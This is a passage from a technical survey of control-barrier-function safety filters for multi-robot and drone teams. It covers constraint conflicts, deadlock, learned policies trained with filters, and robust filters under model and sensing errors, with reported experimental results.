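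Designing the barriers for weaker brakes only moves the problem to longer rows of robots. If the barriers are designed for a fraction $\theta$ of the real braking strength, a row of more than $1+1/\theta$ robots can still reach a state from which a violation is unavoidable. The shortest such row has four robots for $\theta=0.5$ and twelve for $\theta=0.1$.

These conflicts come from momentum. If robots could stop instantly, standing still would satisfy every constraint at once. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* proves this for single integrators, idealised robots whose velocity the controller sets directly. Drones are closer to double integrators, whose controller sets only the acceleration.

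Wu and colleagues measured how often constraints conflict in a simulated warehouse with eight robots and four people who ignore the robots. In 5.6% of the states that the team visited, no joint action satisfied every constraint. With fixed shares, at least one robot had no permitted action in 7.6% of the states. Such a robot minimised its violations, with a heavy penalty on each.

Violations occurred in 22 of 100 runs of 40 seconds, and in 70 with 32 robots on four times the floor area. Across four of the five scenarios, the researchers counted 466 violations, and each came within a second after a conflict. Most were shallow, and the median deepest intrusion was between 10% and 17% of the required distance, depending on the scenario.

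These figures are for a hand-designed controller used with the filter. With the same filter and a policy trained with multi-agent PPO, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 22% to 12% for eight robots and from 70% to 65% for 32. The policy had learned to avoid some conflicts, but without the filter it violated safety in every run.

### Deadlock

A filter can also keep robots safe by bringing them to a standstill. Suppose two robots meet head-on and each has its goal behind the other. Both policies command forward motion, and the nearest permitted action is to move forward more slowly, or to stand still once the robots are at the minimum distance. A step sideways would be safe and would let them pass each other, but it is further from the policies' commands, so the quadratic program does not return it.

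A common remedy adds a sideways component to the desired motion before the filter acts. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* does this in its reference controller, where the component grows as the obstacle gets closer and more directly in the way. When an obstacle is straight ahead with half a metre of clearance, the robot aims about 27 degrees to its left. Two robots that follow this rule both turn left and pass each other. *Strategic Pseudo-Goal Perturbation for Deadlock-Free Multi-Agent Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2024) also keeps the barrier filter, but perturbs the goals rather than the desired motion.

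Rules like these handle simple encounters. In dense traffic, it is better to keep robots from all arriving at the same place at once, which a trained policy can learn to do.

### Layered Safe MARL

Choi and colleagues developed Layered Safe MARL in their work on leaky corners. It combines a filter for pairs of robots with a policy that learns to avoid crowded encounters. They tested it on Crazyflie drones and simulated air taxis.

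The braking barrier doesn't work for air taxis, because they must fly at 30 m/s or more for their wings to hold them up. At their usual 57 m/s and a maximum turning rate of 0.1 radians per second, their tightest turn has a radius of 570 m. No simple formula captures how the positions, headings and speeds of two air taxis determine whether they can still avoid each other.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the answer numerically. For each relative state $s$ of two vehicles, it finds

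$$V(s)=\max_{\text{actions of both}}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \mathrm{dist}(s(t)),$$

the smallest distance that will ever separate them if both do their best to stay apart. In simplified form, the computation covers the possible states with a grid and sets $V(s)$ to the present distance. It then repeatedly replaces each value with

$$\min\big\{\mathrm{dist}(s),\ \max_{u}V(s')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under the joint action $u$, until the values stop changing. The barrier function is $h=V-D$. Its safe set is the largest possible one for two vehicles, because it contains every state from which they can still avoid each other.

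The relative state of two air taxis has five components, and computing the barrier took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Three air taxis would need nine components. With 50 grid points per component, the grid would grow from about 300 million points to about 2,000 trillion, so Choi and colleagues compute barriers only for pairs.

They compute a second function, $V_{\text{worst}}$, to find where pairs might conflict. It assumes that the other vehicle tries to get as close as possible. If $V_{\text{worst}}\ge D$, a vehicle can stay safe whatever the other one does. If at most one neighbour is close enough to violate this condition, the vehicle can coordinate with that neighbour, and all the others can keep away from the vehicle however it moves.

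The conflict range is the smallest distance beyond which $V_{\text{worst}}\ge D$ for all speeds and headings. For air taxis with a minimum separation of 670 m, it is 1.4 km. For Crazyflies with a minimum separation of 50 cm, Choi and colleagues give a range of 1 m, which looks too small. It matches the distance that two cooperating drones need at their normal speed of 0.5 m/s each. At their top speed of 1 m/s each, two drones flying head-on from 1 m apart could not keep the minimum separation even if both braked and swerved. The filter's guarantee for two drones does not depend on the conflict range, because the range only affects the training reward.

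In flight, each drone evaluates $h$ for every neighbour it observes, and its filter corrects the policy's action only for the most urgent neighbour, the one with the lowest value. The quadratic program then has a single constraint, so there are no conflicts between constraints, but the correction does not account for the other neighbours. Also, if the first drone picks the second while the second picks the third, the first drone's filter relies on an evasive action that the second drone never computes.

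The policy therefore has to keep such situations rare. Training starts without a filter or any safety penalty, so that the policy first learns the task. Halfway through, the filter comes on with a minimum distance of zero, which then grows to its full value. From then on, training also penalises the policy whenever two or more neighbours are within the conflict range. The penalty is larger the further inside the range they are and the faster they approach. There is no penalty for a single neighbour, because the filter can handle it.

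#### Experiments with Crazyflies

In simulation, Choi and colleagues compared their method, Layered Safe MARL, with DGPPO and with a hand-designed barrier that ignores the drones' acceleration limits. All three did well with four drones, the number used in training. When eight drones swapped between two lines, the share of recorded moments with drones too close together rose to 9.1% for DGPPO and 8.8% for the hand-designed barrier. Layered Safe MARL had no such moments in 25 runs. DGPPO's task was harder because it works without the equations of motion.

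A further test compared different training penalties, always with the filter active in flight. Six drones each had to pass three waypoints, the first two of which were the same for all drones. Policies trained without any safety component reached 2.11 waypoints on average and spent 21.9% of the time with several neighbours inside the conflict range. The full method reached 2.42 waypoints and reduced that share to 15.1%. Penalising every filter intervention reduced it to 6.9%, but made the policies too conservative to do the task, and the drones reached only 1.74 waypoints.

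The conflict penalty did not help in every case. With three drones, a policy trained with the filter but without any penalty reached slightly more waypoints than the full method (2.78 versus 2.71) and took less time.

Three real Crazyflies then flew through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing through, so that drone had to circle back. The comparison illustrates how a filter can delay drones whose policy was trained without it, but it is based on only one recorded flight per policy.

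#### Experiments with air taxis

The air-taxi simulations used routes around San Francisco Bay at the traffic levels planners expect at peak times, with a minimum separation of about 460 m. In one scenario, eight taxis merged into a single corridor, and in the other, 16 taxis flew along two crossing corridors. The table gives averages over 25 runs. Its last two columns show the share of recorded moments when taxis were too close together and the share when several were inside the conflict range.

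| Scenario | Training | Travel time | Too close | Several in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and conflict penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

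The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. It more than halved the time taxis spent too close together when merging, but at the crossing it did no better than training without any safety component. Training with the filter alone made the crossing more dangerous, perhaps because the policy came to rely on a filter that handles one neighbour at a time.

Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only two vehicles, which is consistent with the remaining violations. The conflict range keeps a vehicle's own constraints from conflicting, but its neighbours may still get in each other's way while avoiding it, and checking every combination remains an open problem. The method also works only in a horizontal plane, so it cannot use height to separate vehicles.

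### Training with a filter and flying without one

A joint filter becomes expensive as the team grows, because the number of pairs rises from three for three robots to 190 for twenty. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin measured 0.3 ms per decision for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the time available. The central computer also has to collect every robot's state and proposed action first. Their policy takes 0.6 ms on each robot at any team size and needs no communication. They therefore use the filter only in training. (Fixed shares are another way to avoid the joint program. In the warehouse simulations, the filter of Wu and colleagues never took more than 6.1 ms per step.)

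Simply switching the filter off after training is unsafe. If a policy outputs a command to fly straight at a neighbour, the filter brakes and prevents a collision, so the training algorithm associates the dangerous command with a good outcome. Policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, collided in 98% of runs once the filter was removed.

Gadipudi and colleagues make two changes. First, they train the policy only on the actions that the robots carried out after the filter's correction, and the policy imitates the more successful ones more strongly. Because the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, the policy never learns from these actions how to escape from one. The second change, which they call distillation, teaches this without flying any robot into a near-collision. They generate states in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle and moving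 closer, compute the filter's output, and train the policy to copy it.

The table shows what each part contributes. The policies were trained with three double-integrator robots and four obstacles, then run without a filter in 300 simulations per test, in which the robots had to cross to the opposite side of a circle.

| Training | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
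|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic behind the filter | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Learning from corrected actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. Learning from rewards helps the larger team reach its goals but makes it collide more often, and the balance depends on how much weight distillation gets. At a fifth of the usual weight, teams of the original three robots still had no collisions and reached 97.9% of their goals, but teams of 16 collided in 36% of runs, a problem that testing only three robots would not have revealed.

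Across all the training scenes, policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 runs, a third of which had only one robot. Policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of runs with three robots and four obstacles. Their robots cut through narrow gaps where the robots with local sensing waited.

#### What remains of the guarantee

For single integrators, Gadipudi and colleagues can bound the damage that imperfect copying does. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy's action falls short of the filter's inequality, and let $\alpha(h)=\alpha h$. Then each step of length $\Delta t$ satisfies

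$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_k)-\Delta t\,\nu(x_k).$$

The first term shrinks old errors at every step, so they do not accumulate. If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. In the simulations, $\alpha$ was 3 per second, and the filter kept an extra 20 cm between robots. Two robots therefore cannot touch as long as $\nu$ stays below 0.6 m/s.

Training makes $\nu$ small on average over the states used for distillation, but it cannot ensure that $\nu$ stays below such a limit in every state. Gadipudi and colleagues turn this average into a bound on the probability of a collision, provided the robots do not visit bad states much more often than training sampled them. The bound is loose. For one of their five-robot policies, $\nu$ was typically about 0.05 m/s. With the 7.5 cm margin around obstacles, the bound on the collision probability is then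 up to about 4% per obstacle per step. Summed over a run of 1,000 steps, it exceeds 100%, although the policy collided in only 0.7% of runs.

The theory is even weaker for double integrators, which resemble real drones more closely. The error from acting in discrete steps can use up nearly the whole safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests instead. The filter also lacks a strict guarantee for double integrators, because its optimization problem may have no solution, in which case it allows a small constraint violation. But an active filter still corrects bad actions as they arise, which does not happen when a policy runs alone.

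On real Crazyflies, 17 of 18 flights without a filter ended with every drone at its goal and no contact. Two of these flights had five drones, although the policy was trained with three. In the remaining flight, two drones touched in the central opening of a tight row of obstacles. They followed their commands accurately, but the policy steered them into each other.

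## Safety filters when part of the dynamics is unknown

A filter that overestimates braking can let robots reach a state where they can no longer keep a safe distance. In the braking example, two robots are 1.5 m apart, approach each other at a relative speed of 1.3 m/s and must stay 0.5 m apart, which leaves 1.0 m for stopping. The filter's model assumes a relative braking rate of 1.0 m/s², at which they stop within 0.85 m. If weak batteries reduce the real rate to 0.7 m/s², they need $1.3^2/(2\times0.7)\approx1.21$ m and stop only 0.29 m apart, even if both brake fully from that moment.

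### Allowing for every error in a set

A robust filter enforces the barrier condition for every model error within stated limits. Suppose the robots may lose up to $\bar\delta$ of the braking $u$ that the filter commands. The full loss is the worst case, so a head-on approach now requires

$$u\ \ge\ \frac{a\,w}{\sqrt{2a(d-D)}}-\gamma h^3+\bar\delta .$$

With $\bar\delta=0.3$ m/s² and everything else as before, this comes to 0.92 + 0.3 = 1.22 m/s², but the filter can command at most 1.0 m/s². Adding a margin to the condition is not enough, so the barrier function must also use the braking that remains in the worst case, $a=0.7$ m/s². With 1 m to spare, the highest safe closing speed falls from 1.41 to 1.18 m/s, and the robots may approach at 1.3 m/s only while they are at least 1.71 m apart. Inside this smaller safe set, the first term never exceeds 0.7 m/s², so the filter never has to command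 more than 1.0 m/s².

The same idea works for any model of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+d$, where $f$ and $g$ are known and $d$ is the model error. If each component $d_i$ lies within $r_i$ of a best estimate $\mu_i$, the robust condition is

$$\nabla h^\top\big(f+gu+\mu\big)-\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\Big|\,r_i\ \ge\ -\alpha(h).$$

The sum is the most that the errors together can subtract from $\dot h$. It is a fixed number in a given state, so the condition stays linear in the action and the filter is still a quadratic program. Both $\mu$ and $r$ must still be found. The small network that Hsieh and colleagues trained on 28 seconds of flight could supply a $\mu$ for downwash, but a filter also needs a bound on the network's error.

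### Learning the error from past motion

Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, obtain both quantities from data. They control one robot among other agents it cannot command. The robot has a good model of its own motion but only a rough prediction of each other agent's, so the main unknown is what the other agents will do next.

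After each step, the robot computes how far the motion departed from the prediction:

$$d_t = x_{t+1}-f(x_t)-g(x_t)u_t .$$

It does the same for the other agents, but without the action term, because it does not know their actions. A Gaussian process then predicts the next error, on the assumption that similar states have similar errors. The similarity of two states is

$$\kappa(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\Big).$$

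Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities among the recorded states, $k_*$ the similarities between the new state and the recorded ones, and $y$ the recorded errors. For a single error component, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu=k_*^\top K^{-1}y,\qquad s^2=\sigma^2-k_*^\top K^{-1}k_* .$$

Suppose the only record is a braking loss of 0.3 m/s². In the state where it was recorded, the process predicts a loss of 0.3 m/s² with no uncertainty. At a distance $l$ from that state, it predicts 0.18 m/s² with a standard deviation of $0.8\sigma$. Far away, the prediction returns to zero and the standard deviation to $\sigma$.

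The formula for $s$ contains the recorded states but not the recorded errors, so the predicted uncertainty does not grow if a neighbour starts to behave erratically. The width of the bounds depends largely on $\sigma$ and $l$, which Cheng and colleagues fit beforehand to simulated interactions. They also fit a matrix that describes how the components of the error vary together.

The error has four components, for position and velocity in the plane. If it follows the predicted normal distribution, it lies with probability $1-\delta$ in the ellipsoid

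$$(d-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(d-\mu)\le k_\delta ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the predicted covariance matrix. (Here $\delta$ is a probability, not a loss of braking.) For 95% and four components, $k_\delta$ is 9.49, so the ellipsoid reaches 3.08 standard deviations from its centre along each axis. Using the ellipsoid directly would make the optimization too slow, so the researchers enclose it in a box with sides along the same axes.

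The filter must now satisfy the barrier condition for every error in the box. This is harder in discrete time than in the formula above, because the error changes both the next distance and the next velocity, and the condition multiplies the two. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition that is linear in the error for any given action. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner. Duality, a standard optimization technique, expresses that minimum using a few extra variables, so the filter doesn't need to check every corner. The result is again a quadratic program.

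In 1,000 simulated trials, the robot crossed an area with 3 to 12 other agents. About half of the agents headed for their goals without avoiding anyone, and the rest avoided collisions to varying degrees. The robot collided in 15.0% of the trials with a filter that treated the predictions as exact, and in 1.5% of the same trials with the robust filter, which used a 95% ellipsoid. The average distance to a collision in the safe trials was almost the same for both filters (7.4 and 7.3 in the simulator's units), so the robust filter did not reduce collisions just by keeping the robot far from everyone. The comparison does not include how often or how quickly the robot reached its goal. The agents also resembled those in the training data, so the result does not cover unfamiliar kinds of agents.

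The method assumes that the robot observes every position and velocity perfectly, and that the errors are normally distributed. The published figures allow a rough check of the second assumption. About 3% of the errors fell outside the two-standard-deviation ellipsoid and about 1% outside the three-standard-deviation one, so about a third of the errors outside the smaller ellipsoid were also outside the larger. For a normal distribution with four components, that share would be 15%. Very large errors were therefore more common, relative to moderately large ones, than they would be under a normal distribution.

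The braking example also doesn't fully fit this model, in which the error depends on the state but not on the action. With weak brakes, the error grows with the braking command. Gentle braking at 0.2 m/s² falls short by only 0.06 m/s², while full braking falls short by 0.3 m/s². A Gaussian process trained on gentle manoeuvres would therefore predict a small error just before an emergency stop.

### From one step to a whole run

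The main theorem of Cheng and colleagues states that the filter avoids collisions with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof shows only that the error lies inside the box with this probability at one step, and that the barrier condition then holds for that step.

If the errors are independent, a 95% bound per step holds for all 100 steps with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The box is larger than the ellipsoid and covers about 99.2% of normally distributed errors, but the probability over 100 steps is still only 44%. With several neighbours, the bound has to hold for each of them.

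The steps may also be far from independent. If the error comes from a heavy battery, for example, it may lie outside the box throughout one run and inside it throughout the next. The bound could then hold throughout nearly 95% of runs, but in the rest the robots would be flying with a wrong bound the entire time.

None of these percentages predicts the collision rate. An error outside the box can cause a collision only if a neighbour is close and the error points the wrong way, and the filter can often correct it at the next step. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental result that 98.5% of trials had no collision.

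The designer can get a valid bound for the whole run by dividing the permitted risk among the steps, whether or not the steps are independent. For a total risk of 5% over 100 steps, each step may fail with a probability of 0.05%. If the errors are normally distributed, the box then has to reach 4.47 standard deviations instead of 3.08, which makes it 45% wider. That may be acceptable, but the calculation assumes that even very rare errors follow the normal distribution. There are few data to check this assumption in that range, and the simulated errors already seem to fit it badly there.

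### What later methods need to know in advance

Some methods avoid the problem of repeated small risks by assuming a hard limit on the unknown function. The Gaussian process of Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, needs a number $b$ that limits the function's norm, roughly a measure of how large it is and how sharply it varies. The difference between the true error and the prediction is then at most $B\,s$ in every state, with

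$$B=\sqrt{b^2-y^\top\Omega^{-1}y+p}\,,$$

where $p$ is the number of recorded data points and $\Omega$ is $K$ plus a term for measurement noise. This bound holds throughout a run, so no risk accumulates. It is also wide. If the recorded errors contain no noise, $B$ is at least $\sqrt p$, so 100 data points give a bound of at least ten standard deviations. If the designer picks too small a $b$, the guarantee is lost.

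The method of Gutierrez and Hoagg can also learn while the robot moves. Each new data point replaces an old one. Some stored points keep the model accurate near the current state, and the rest cover other states. Among the rest, the method drops the point most similar to the others. With $p$ stored points, an update takes on the order of $p^2$ operations instead of $p^3$, or 10,000 instead of a million for 100 points. Gutierrez and Hoagg demonstrated the method on a pendulum and on a single robot with wheels.

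A Lipschitz constant is a simpler limit on how quickly the unknown function can change from one state to another. If robots lose 0.1 m/s² of braking at a speed of 1 m/s, and the loss changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in speed, they lose at most 0.3 m/s² at 2 m/s. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) uses this reasoning to bound the error of a neural network called K-DAREK. The bound widens with the distance to the nearest of a set of selected training points.

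The result depends heavily on the assumed constant. When Ataei and colleagues tested the bound on a noisy cosine curve, 1.5% of the true values fell outside it with their full estimate of the constant, 6.6% with half that estimate, and 44.5% with a tenth. The network's prediction error hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only the network's accuracy would not notice that the bound had become unreliable.

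Even with a correct constant, K-DAREK's bound can be much wider than that of an ordinary Gaussian process. Five test curves each had a bump in the middle, where there was no training data. K-DAREK's bound covered the bump in all five cases and the Gaussian process's bound failed in only one, but K-DAREK's was 12 to 24 times as wide.

They then used the bounds in the robust filter of Cheng's group and tested it on one simulated car driving among others. At the lowest of three levels of acceleration noise, collisions fell from 1.8% of runs with an older version of the method to 1.1% with K-DAREK. The car got stuck in 3.5% of runs, up from 2.8%, and the success rate stayed at 95.3%. With 450 runs per method, the difference is about three runs that ended in a standstill instead of a collision.

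#### Adapting to the disturbance during flight

A robust filter with a fixed limit has to allow for the strongest wind even in still air. An adaptive filter instead estimates the current disturbance and allows for that. In the classical version, the engineer supplies the form of the disturbance, such as a constant force or one proportional to position, and the filter estimates only the coefficients.

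*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the assumed form is wrong. A 38 g Crazyflie flew figures of eight around two obstacles while three box fans blew air at it at 7.6 m/s. The wind was strong in one part of the room and weak elsewhere, so neither of the two assumed forms was right. The paper's own filter replaces the fixed form with a small neural network that it retrains about twice a second. Weighted conformal prediction then sets the error bound to the value that 90% of the network's errors from roughly the last second fall below, with newer errors counting for more.

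The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Filter | Time too close | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Adaptive, disturbance proportional to position | 53.1% | 6 cm |
| Adaptive, constant disturbance | 53.0% | 6 cm |
| Neural, first trained on 4 s of the flight | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Neural, first trained on 20 s of the flight | 0.38% | 16 cm |
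| Neural, trained beforehand on 150 s | 0.41% | 14 cm |
| Neural, trained beforehand on 300 s | 1.38% | 12 cm |

The neural filters let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did and were far safer than the classical adaptive filters, but the robust filter was the safest. The share of time spent too close does not measure how deep the violations were. With only 4 s of initial data, the drone was rarely too close, but at its worst it was about 12 cm past the limit, further than with either classical filter. More training beforehand brought the drone nearer to the obstacles and increased the violations.

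As in the work of Cheng's group, the probability applies to one moment at a time. In their simulations, Pan and colleagues set the target to 60% because a higher one made the robot too cautious at the start. The simulated robot still stayed safe throughout, so the 60% target does not account for its safety. The bound also relies on an approximate measurement of the disturbance. A second version avoids this approximation but needs Lipschitz constants for the true disturbance. When the simulated disturbance varied over time, the second version kept the robot an average of 2.6 m from the obstacle, compared with 1.6 m for the robust filter and 0.36 m for the approximate version.

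Disturbance observers are an older way to adapt. They feed the difference between predicted and measured motion back into a running estimate, usually assuming that the disturbance, or its rate of change, has a known limit. The estimate takes time to settle. An observer with a time constant of half a second still misses 0.11 m/s² of a 0.3 m/s² braking loss after half a second, by which time the gap between the two robots in the example has shrunk by more than half a metre. *Control barrier function-based obstacle avoidance and formation cooperative control for multi-UAV system* (Sun, 2026) addresses this delay for a formation of fixed-wing drones. An interval observer gives a range that contains the disturbance even before the estimate has settled, and the barrier condition can use the whole range. The evidence comes from simulations.

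#### Bounding the barrier's rate of change directly

The methods so far estimate the error in every component of the motion. But the filter only needs $\dot h$, which is a single number. Urkmez, Sharifi and Heshmati-Alamdari (2026), in *A Distributed Framework for Data-Driven Safe Coordination in Leader–Follower Networks*, bound it directly from earlier runs. Each record $i$ contains the states, the actions and the value of $\dot h$ at one moment. If $\dot h$ changes by at most $J_j$ per unit of the state or action $z_j$, then

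$$\dot h(z)\ \ge\ \dot h_i-\sum_j J_j\,|z_j-z_{i,j}| .$$

(The paper uses separate upper and lower limits for each variable.) If $\dot h=0.5$ was recorded at a point 20 cm away, and $\dot h$ changes by at most 2 per metre, then $\dot h$ is at least 0.1 at the current point. Because the variables $z_j$ include the actions, this bound can also account for weak motors, which a method with a fixed $g$ leaves out.

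The method needs the limits $J_j$ and enough records close to any state the team may reach. Only some of the robots, the leaders, receive commands, and each leader must know the states of its neighbours and their neighbours. Urkmez and colleagues guarantee that the robots stay within radio range, but not that they avoid collisions. Their barrier function is $h=d_{\max}^2-\|x_k-x_j\|^2$ for a link between a leader and another robot, and they use a related pair of functions for links between followers.

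### When data cannot reveal the dynamics

More data usually narrows the error bounds, but this fails if the person or program that produced the data could see something the robot cannot. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives a small example in which a hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability. One action is always safe in the good condition but safe only 10% of the time in the bad one. The operator who produced the records could see the condition and used this action only when the condition was good.

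The action is safe in every record. A robot that takes it without seeing the condition stays safe with a probability of only $0.5\times100\%+0.5\times10\%=55\%$. A million more records of the same kind would not correct the 100% figure, and a Gaussian process trained on them would predict safety with high confidence.

The same could happen to a drone team. Suppose human pilots fly drones close together only after checking that the batteries are full, but the flight logs don't include battery levels. A filter trained on these logs would permit close passes with weak batteries. The bias disappears if the choice of action depends only on what the robot observes, so flights made by the robots' own controller or with random actions are safer sources of data.

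If only biased records exist, Jing and Nakahira replace the barrier condition with one on probabilities. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the probability that the rest of the run stays safe if the robot takes action $u$ now and then follows a fixed reference policy. The filter permits an action only if

$$Q(x,u)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{u'\sim\pi}\big[Q(x,u')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the reference policy. The action must be at least as safe as that policy's average action. The expected probability of a safe run then never falls from one step to the next, so a run that starts with a 90% chance of staying safe keeps at least that chance overall. This covers the whole run, unlike the 95% per step above.

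The hard part is obtaining $Q$ from biased data. One way is to record a variable through which the action has its entire effect. For a car, this might be the brake pressure, if the hidden slipperiness of the road affects the pressure only through the driver's choice. The theory also assumes that, given the visible state, the hidden variable is independent of its earlier values. This excludes a drone with an unusually heavy battery, because the battery's weight doesn't change during the flight.

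In a simulation, a car had to obey changing speed limits for ten steps on a road of unknown slipperiness, with a tolerated risk of 20%. The driver in the recorded data braked harder when the road was slippery. A conventional barrier filter based on this data exceeded the tolerated risk, while the new filter stayed within it. However, the new filter was given an unbiased $Q$, so the comparison tests the safety condition but not the learning of $Q$ from biased data.

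### Wider margins and filters without a permitted action

Larger error limits make a filter safer only while some action is still safe under them. In the braking example, the distance needed to stop from 1.3 m/s is 1.21 m if the filter allows for a braking loss of 0.3 m/s², 1.69 m for a loss of 0.5 m/s², and 4.2 m for 0.8 m/s². If the filter has to allow for a loss of 1.0 m/s², no approach speed is safe at any distance.

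Learning helps when the robots have lost less braking than the designer had to assume, although it cannot restore the braking they have lost. If data show that the loss is between 0 and 0.1 m/s², for instance, the robots need a distance of only 94 cm. They can then safely keep their speed at a distance that would be too short if the loss could be as high as 0.3 m/s².

In a team, wide margins can create conflicts even between stationary robots. Without model error, two stationary robots outside the minimum distance can stay where they are. With an allowance of 0.3 m/s² and $\gamma=1$, the robust condition requires them to accelerate away from each other whenever they are less than about 82 cm apart, in case a disturbance pushes them together. With fixed shares, a stationary robot that has one such neighbour on each side has no permitted action.

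Many of the guarantees do not solve this problem. Gutierrez and Hoagg place no limit on how strongly a robot can brake. Cheng and colleagues assume that the robot can out-accelerate each neighbour in every direction, even after allowing for the error, and their result covers only one neighbour at a time. Wu and colleagues allow small violations, which keeps the filter running, but the guarantee no longer holds when the robots are closest to a collision.

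The condition of Jing and Nakahira can always be met, because the safest available action is at least as safe as the reference policy's actions are on average. But if the reference policy would keep the team safe in only 60% of runs from the starting state, the filter guarantees no more than 60%.

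## Safety filters when positions are only estimated

A filter with a perfect model of the brakes will still act too late if its sensors overestimate the gap. Suppose the two robots in the braking example can brake at a relative 1.0 m/s², but the reported gap of 1.5 m is 0.2 m too large. They then have 0.8 m, instead of 1.0 m, to stop before reaching the 0.5 m minimum, and they need 0.845 m to stop from a closing speed of 1.3 m/s. Even if both brake fully at once, they stop 0.455 m apart.

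The filter computes $h\approx0.11$ m/s from the reported gap, so it doesn't command full braking, although the true value is about −0.04 m/s. If the overestimate persists, the robots can approach until the reported gap is 50 cm and the real gap is 30 cm.

When robots meet head-on, the filter only needs to subtract the largest possible error from every reported gap. At 1.3 m/s, the reported gap must then be at least 1.545 m. In other encounters, a position error also makes the filter miscalculate the direction in which a robot should accelerate, and subtracting a distance does not correct that.

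### A margin that grows with the action

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a condition that covers both effects. The ordinary barrier condition has the form

$$p(x)+q(x)^\top u\ \ge\ 0,\qquad p=\nabla h^\top f+\alpha(h),\quad q^\top=\nabla h^\top g .$$

Here $p$ is the part that does not depend on the action, and $q$ describes how strongly each component of the action raises $h$. The filter knows only the estimate $\hat x$, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true state $x$. If $p$ changes by at most $L_p$ per unit of distance between states, and $q$ by at most $L_q$, then

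$$p(x)+q(x)^\top u\ \ge\ p(\hat x)+q(\hat x)^\top u-\varepsilon\,\big(L_p+L_q\|u\|\big).$$

A filter that keeps the right-hand side non-negative therefore satisfies the true condition wherever the true state is. The margin grows with the error bound. It also grows with the size of the action, because a strong action in a slightly wrong direction does more harm than a weak one. The problem is still convex, though no longer a quadratic program. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) solved it 250 times a second on a robot in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*.

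For two robots in a plane, $q$ is the unit vector that points from the neighbour to the robot, since only acceleration along that line slows the approach. At distances of 0.5 m or more, $q$ changes by at most 2 per metre of position error. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ m, the condition therefore deducts 0.4 m/s² for every 1 m/s² of commanded acceleration. This is much more than necessary, because the true direction differs from the reported one by at most about 23 degrees, so a robot that accelerates directly away from the reported position loses at most 8% of the effect.

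If the action has no upper limit, some action satisfies the condition as long as

$$\varepsilon<\max\Big\{\frac{\|q(\hat x)\|}{L_q},\ \frac{p(\hat x)}{L_p}\Big\}.$$

When the error exceeds the first fraction, each unit of action removes more margin than it adds, so the condition can hold only if the robots are safe without acting. In the plane, this happens at an error of 0.5 m, although accelerating away would still have at least half its effect. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) point out in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* that such bounds can rule out every action even when a valid one exists. A more exact method checks all the states consistent with the estimate instead of using $L_p$ and $L_q$.

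Sometimes no valid action exists. In one of their examples, a robot has to stay between two walls, at −1 and 1, while a force pushes it outwards at a speed equal to its distance from the middle. If the estimate puts the robot in the middle and the error can exceed about 0.58, no action satisfies the condition for every possible position. A push to the left would help if the robot is actually on the right, but endanger it if it is actually on the left. A robot between two neighbours can have the same problem.

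In a second example, the exact method led the simulated system into a region where no action was permitted. Nanayakkara and colleagues add a second barrier that keeps the system where the sign of the helpful action is certain, and further barriers if the second one has the same problem. The added barriers make the safe set smaller, and the theory covers only systems with one control input of unlimited strength.

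#### Tests on a Segway

Cosner and colleagues tested the measurement-robust filter on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, driving at 1 m/s towards a line it was not allowed to cross. The Segway estimated its position with a camera. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 m after comparing these estimates with a motion-capture system. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the true position crossed the line after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed on the safe side. The researchers describe one run with each filter. They also estimated some of the margin's constants from the steepest slope among sampled states, and the true maximum could be higher.

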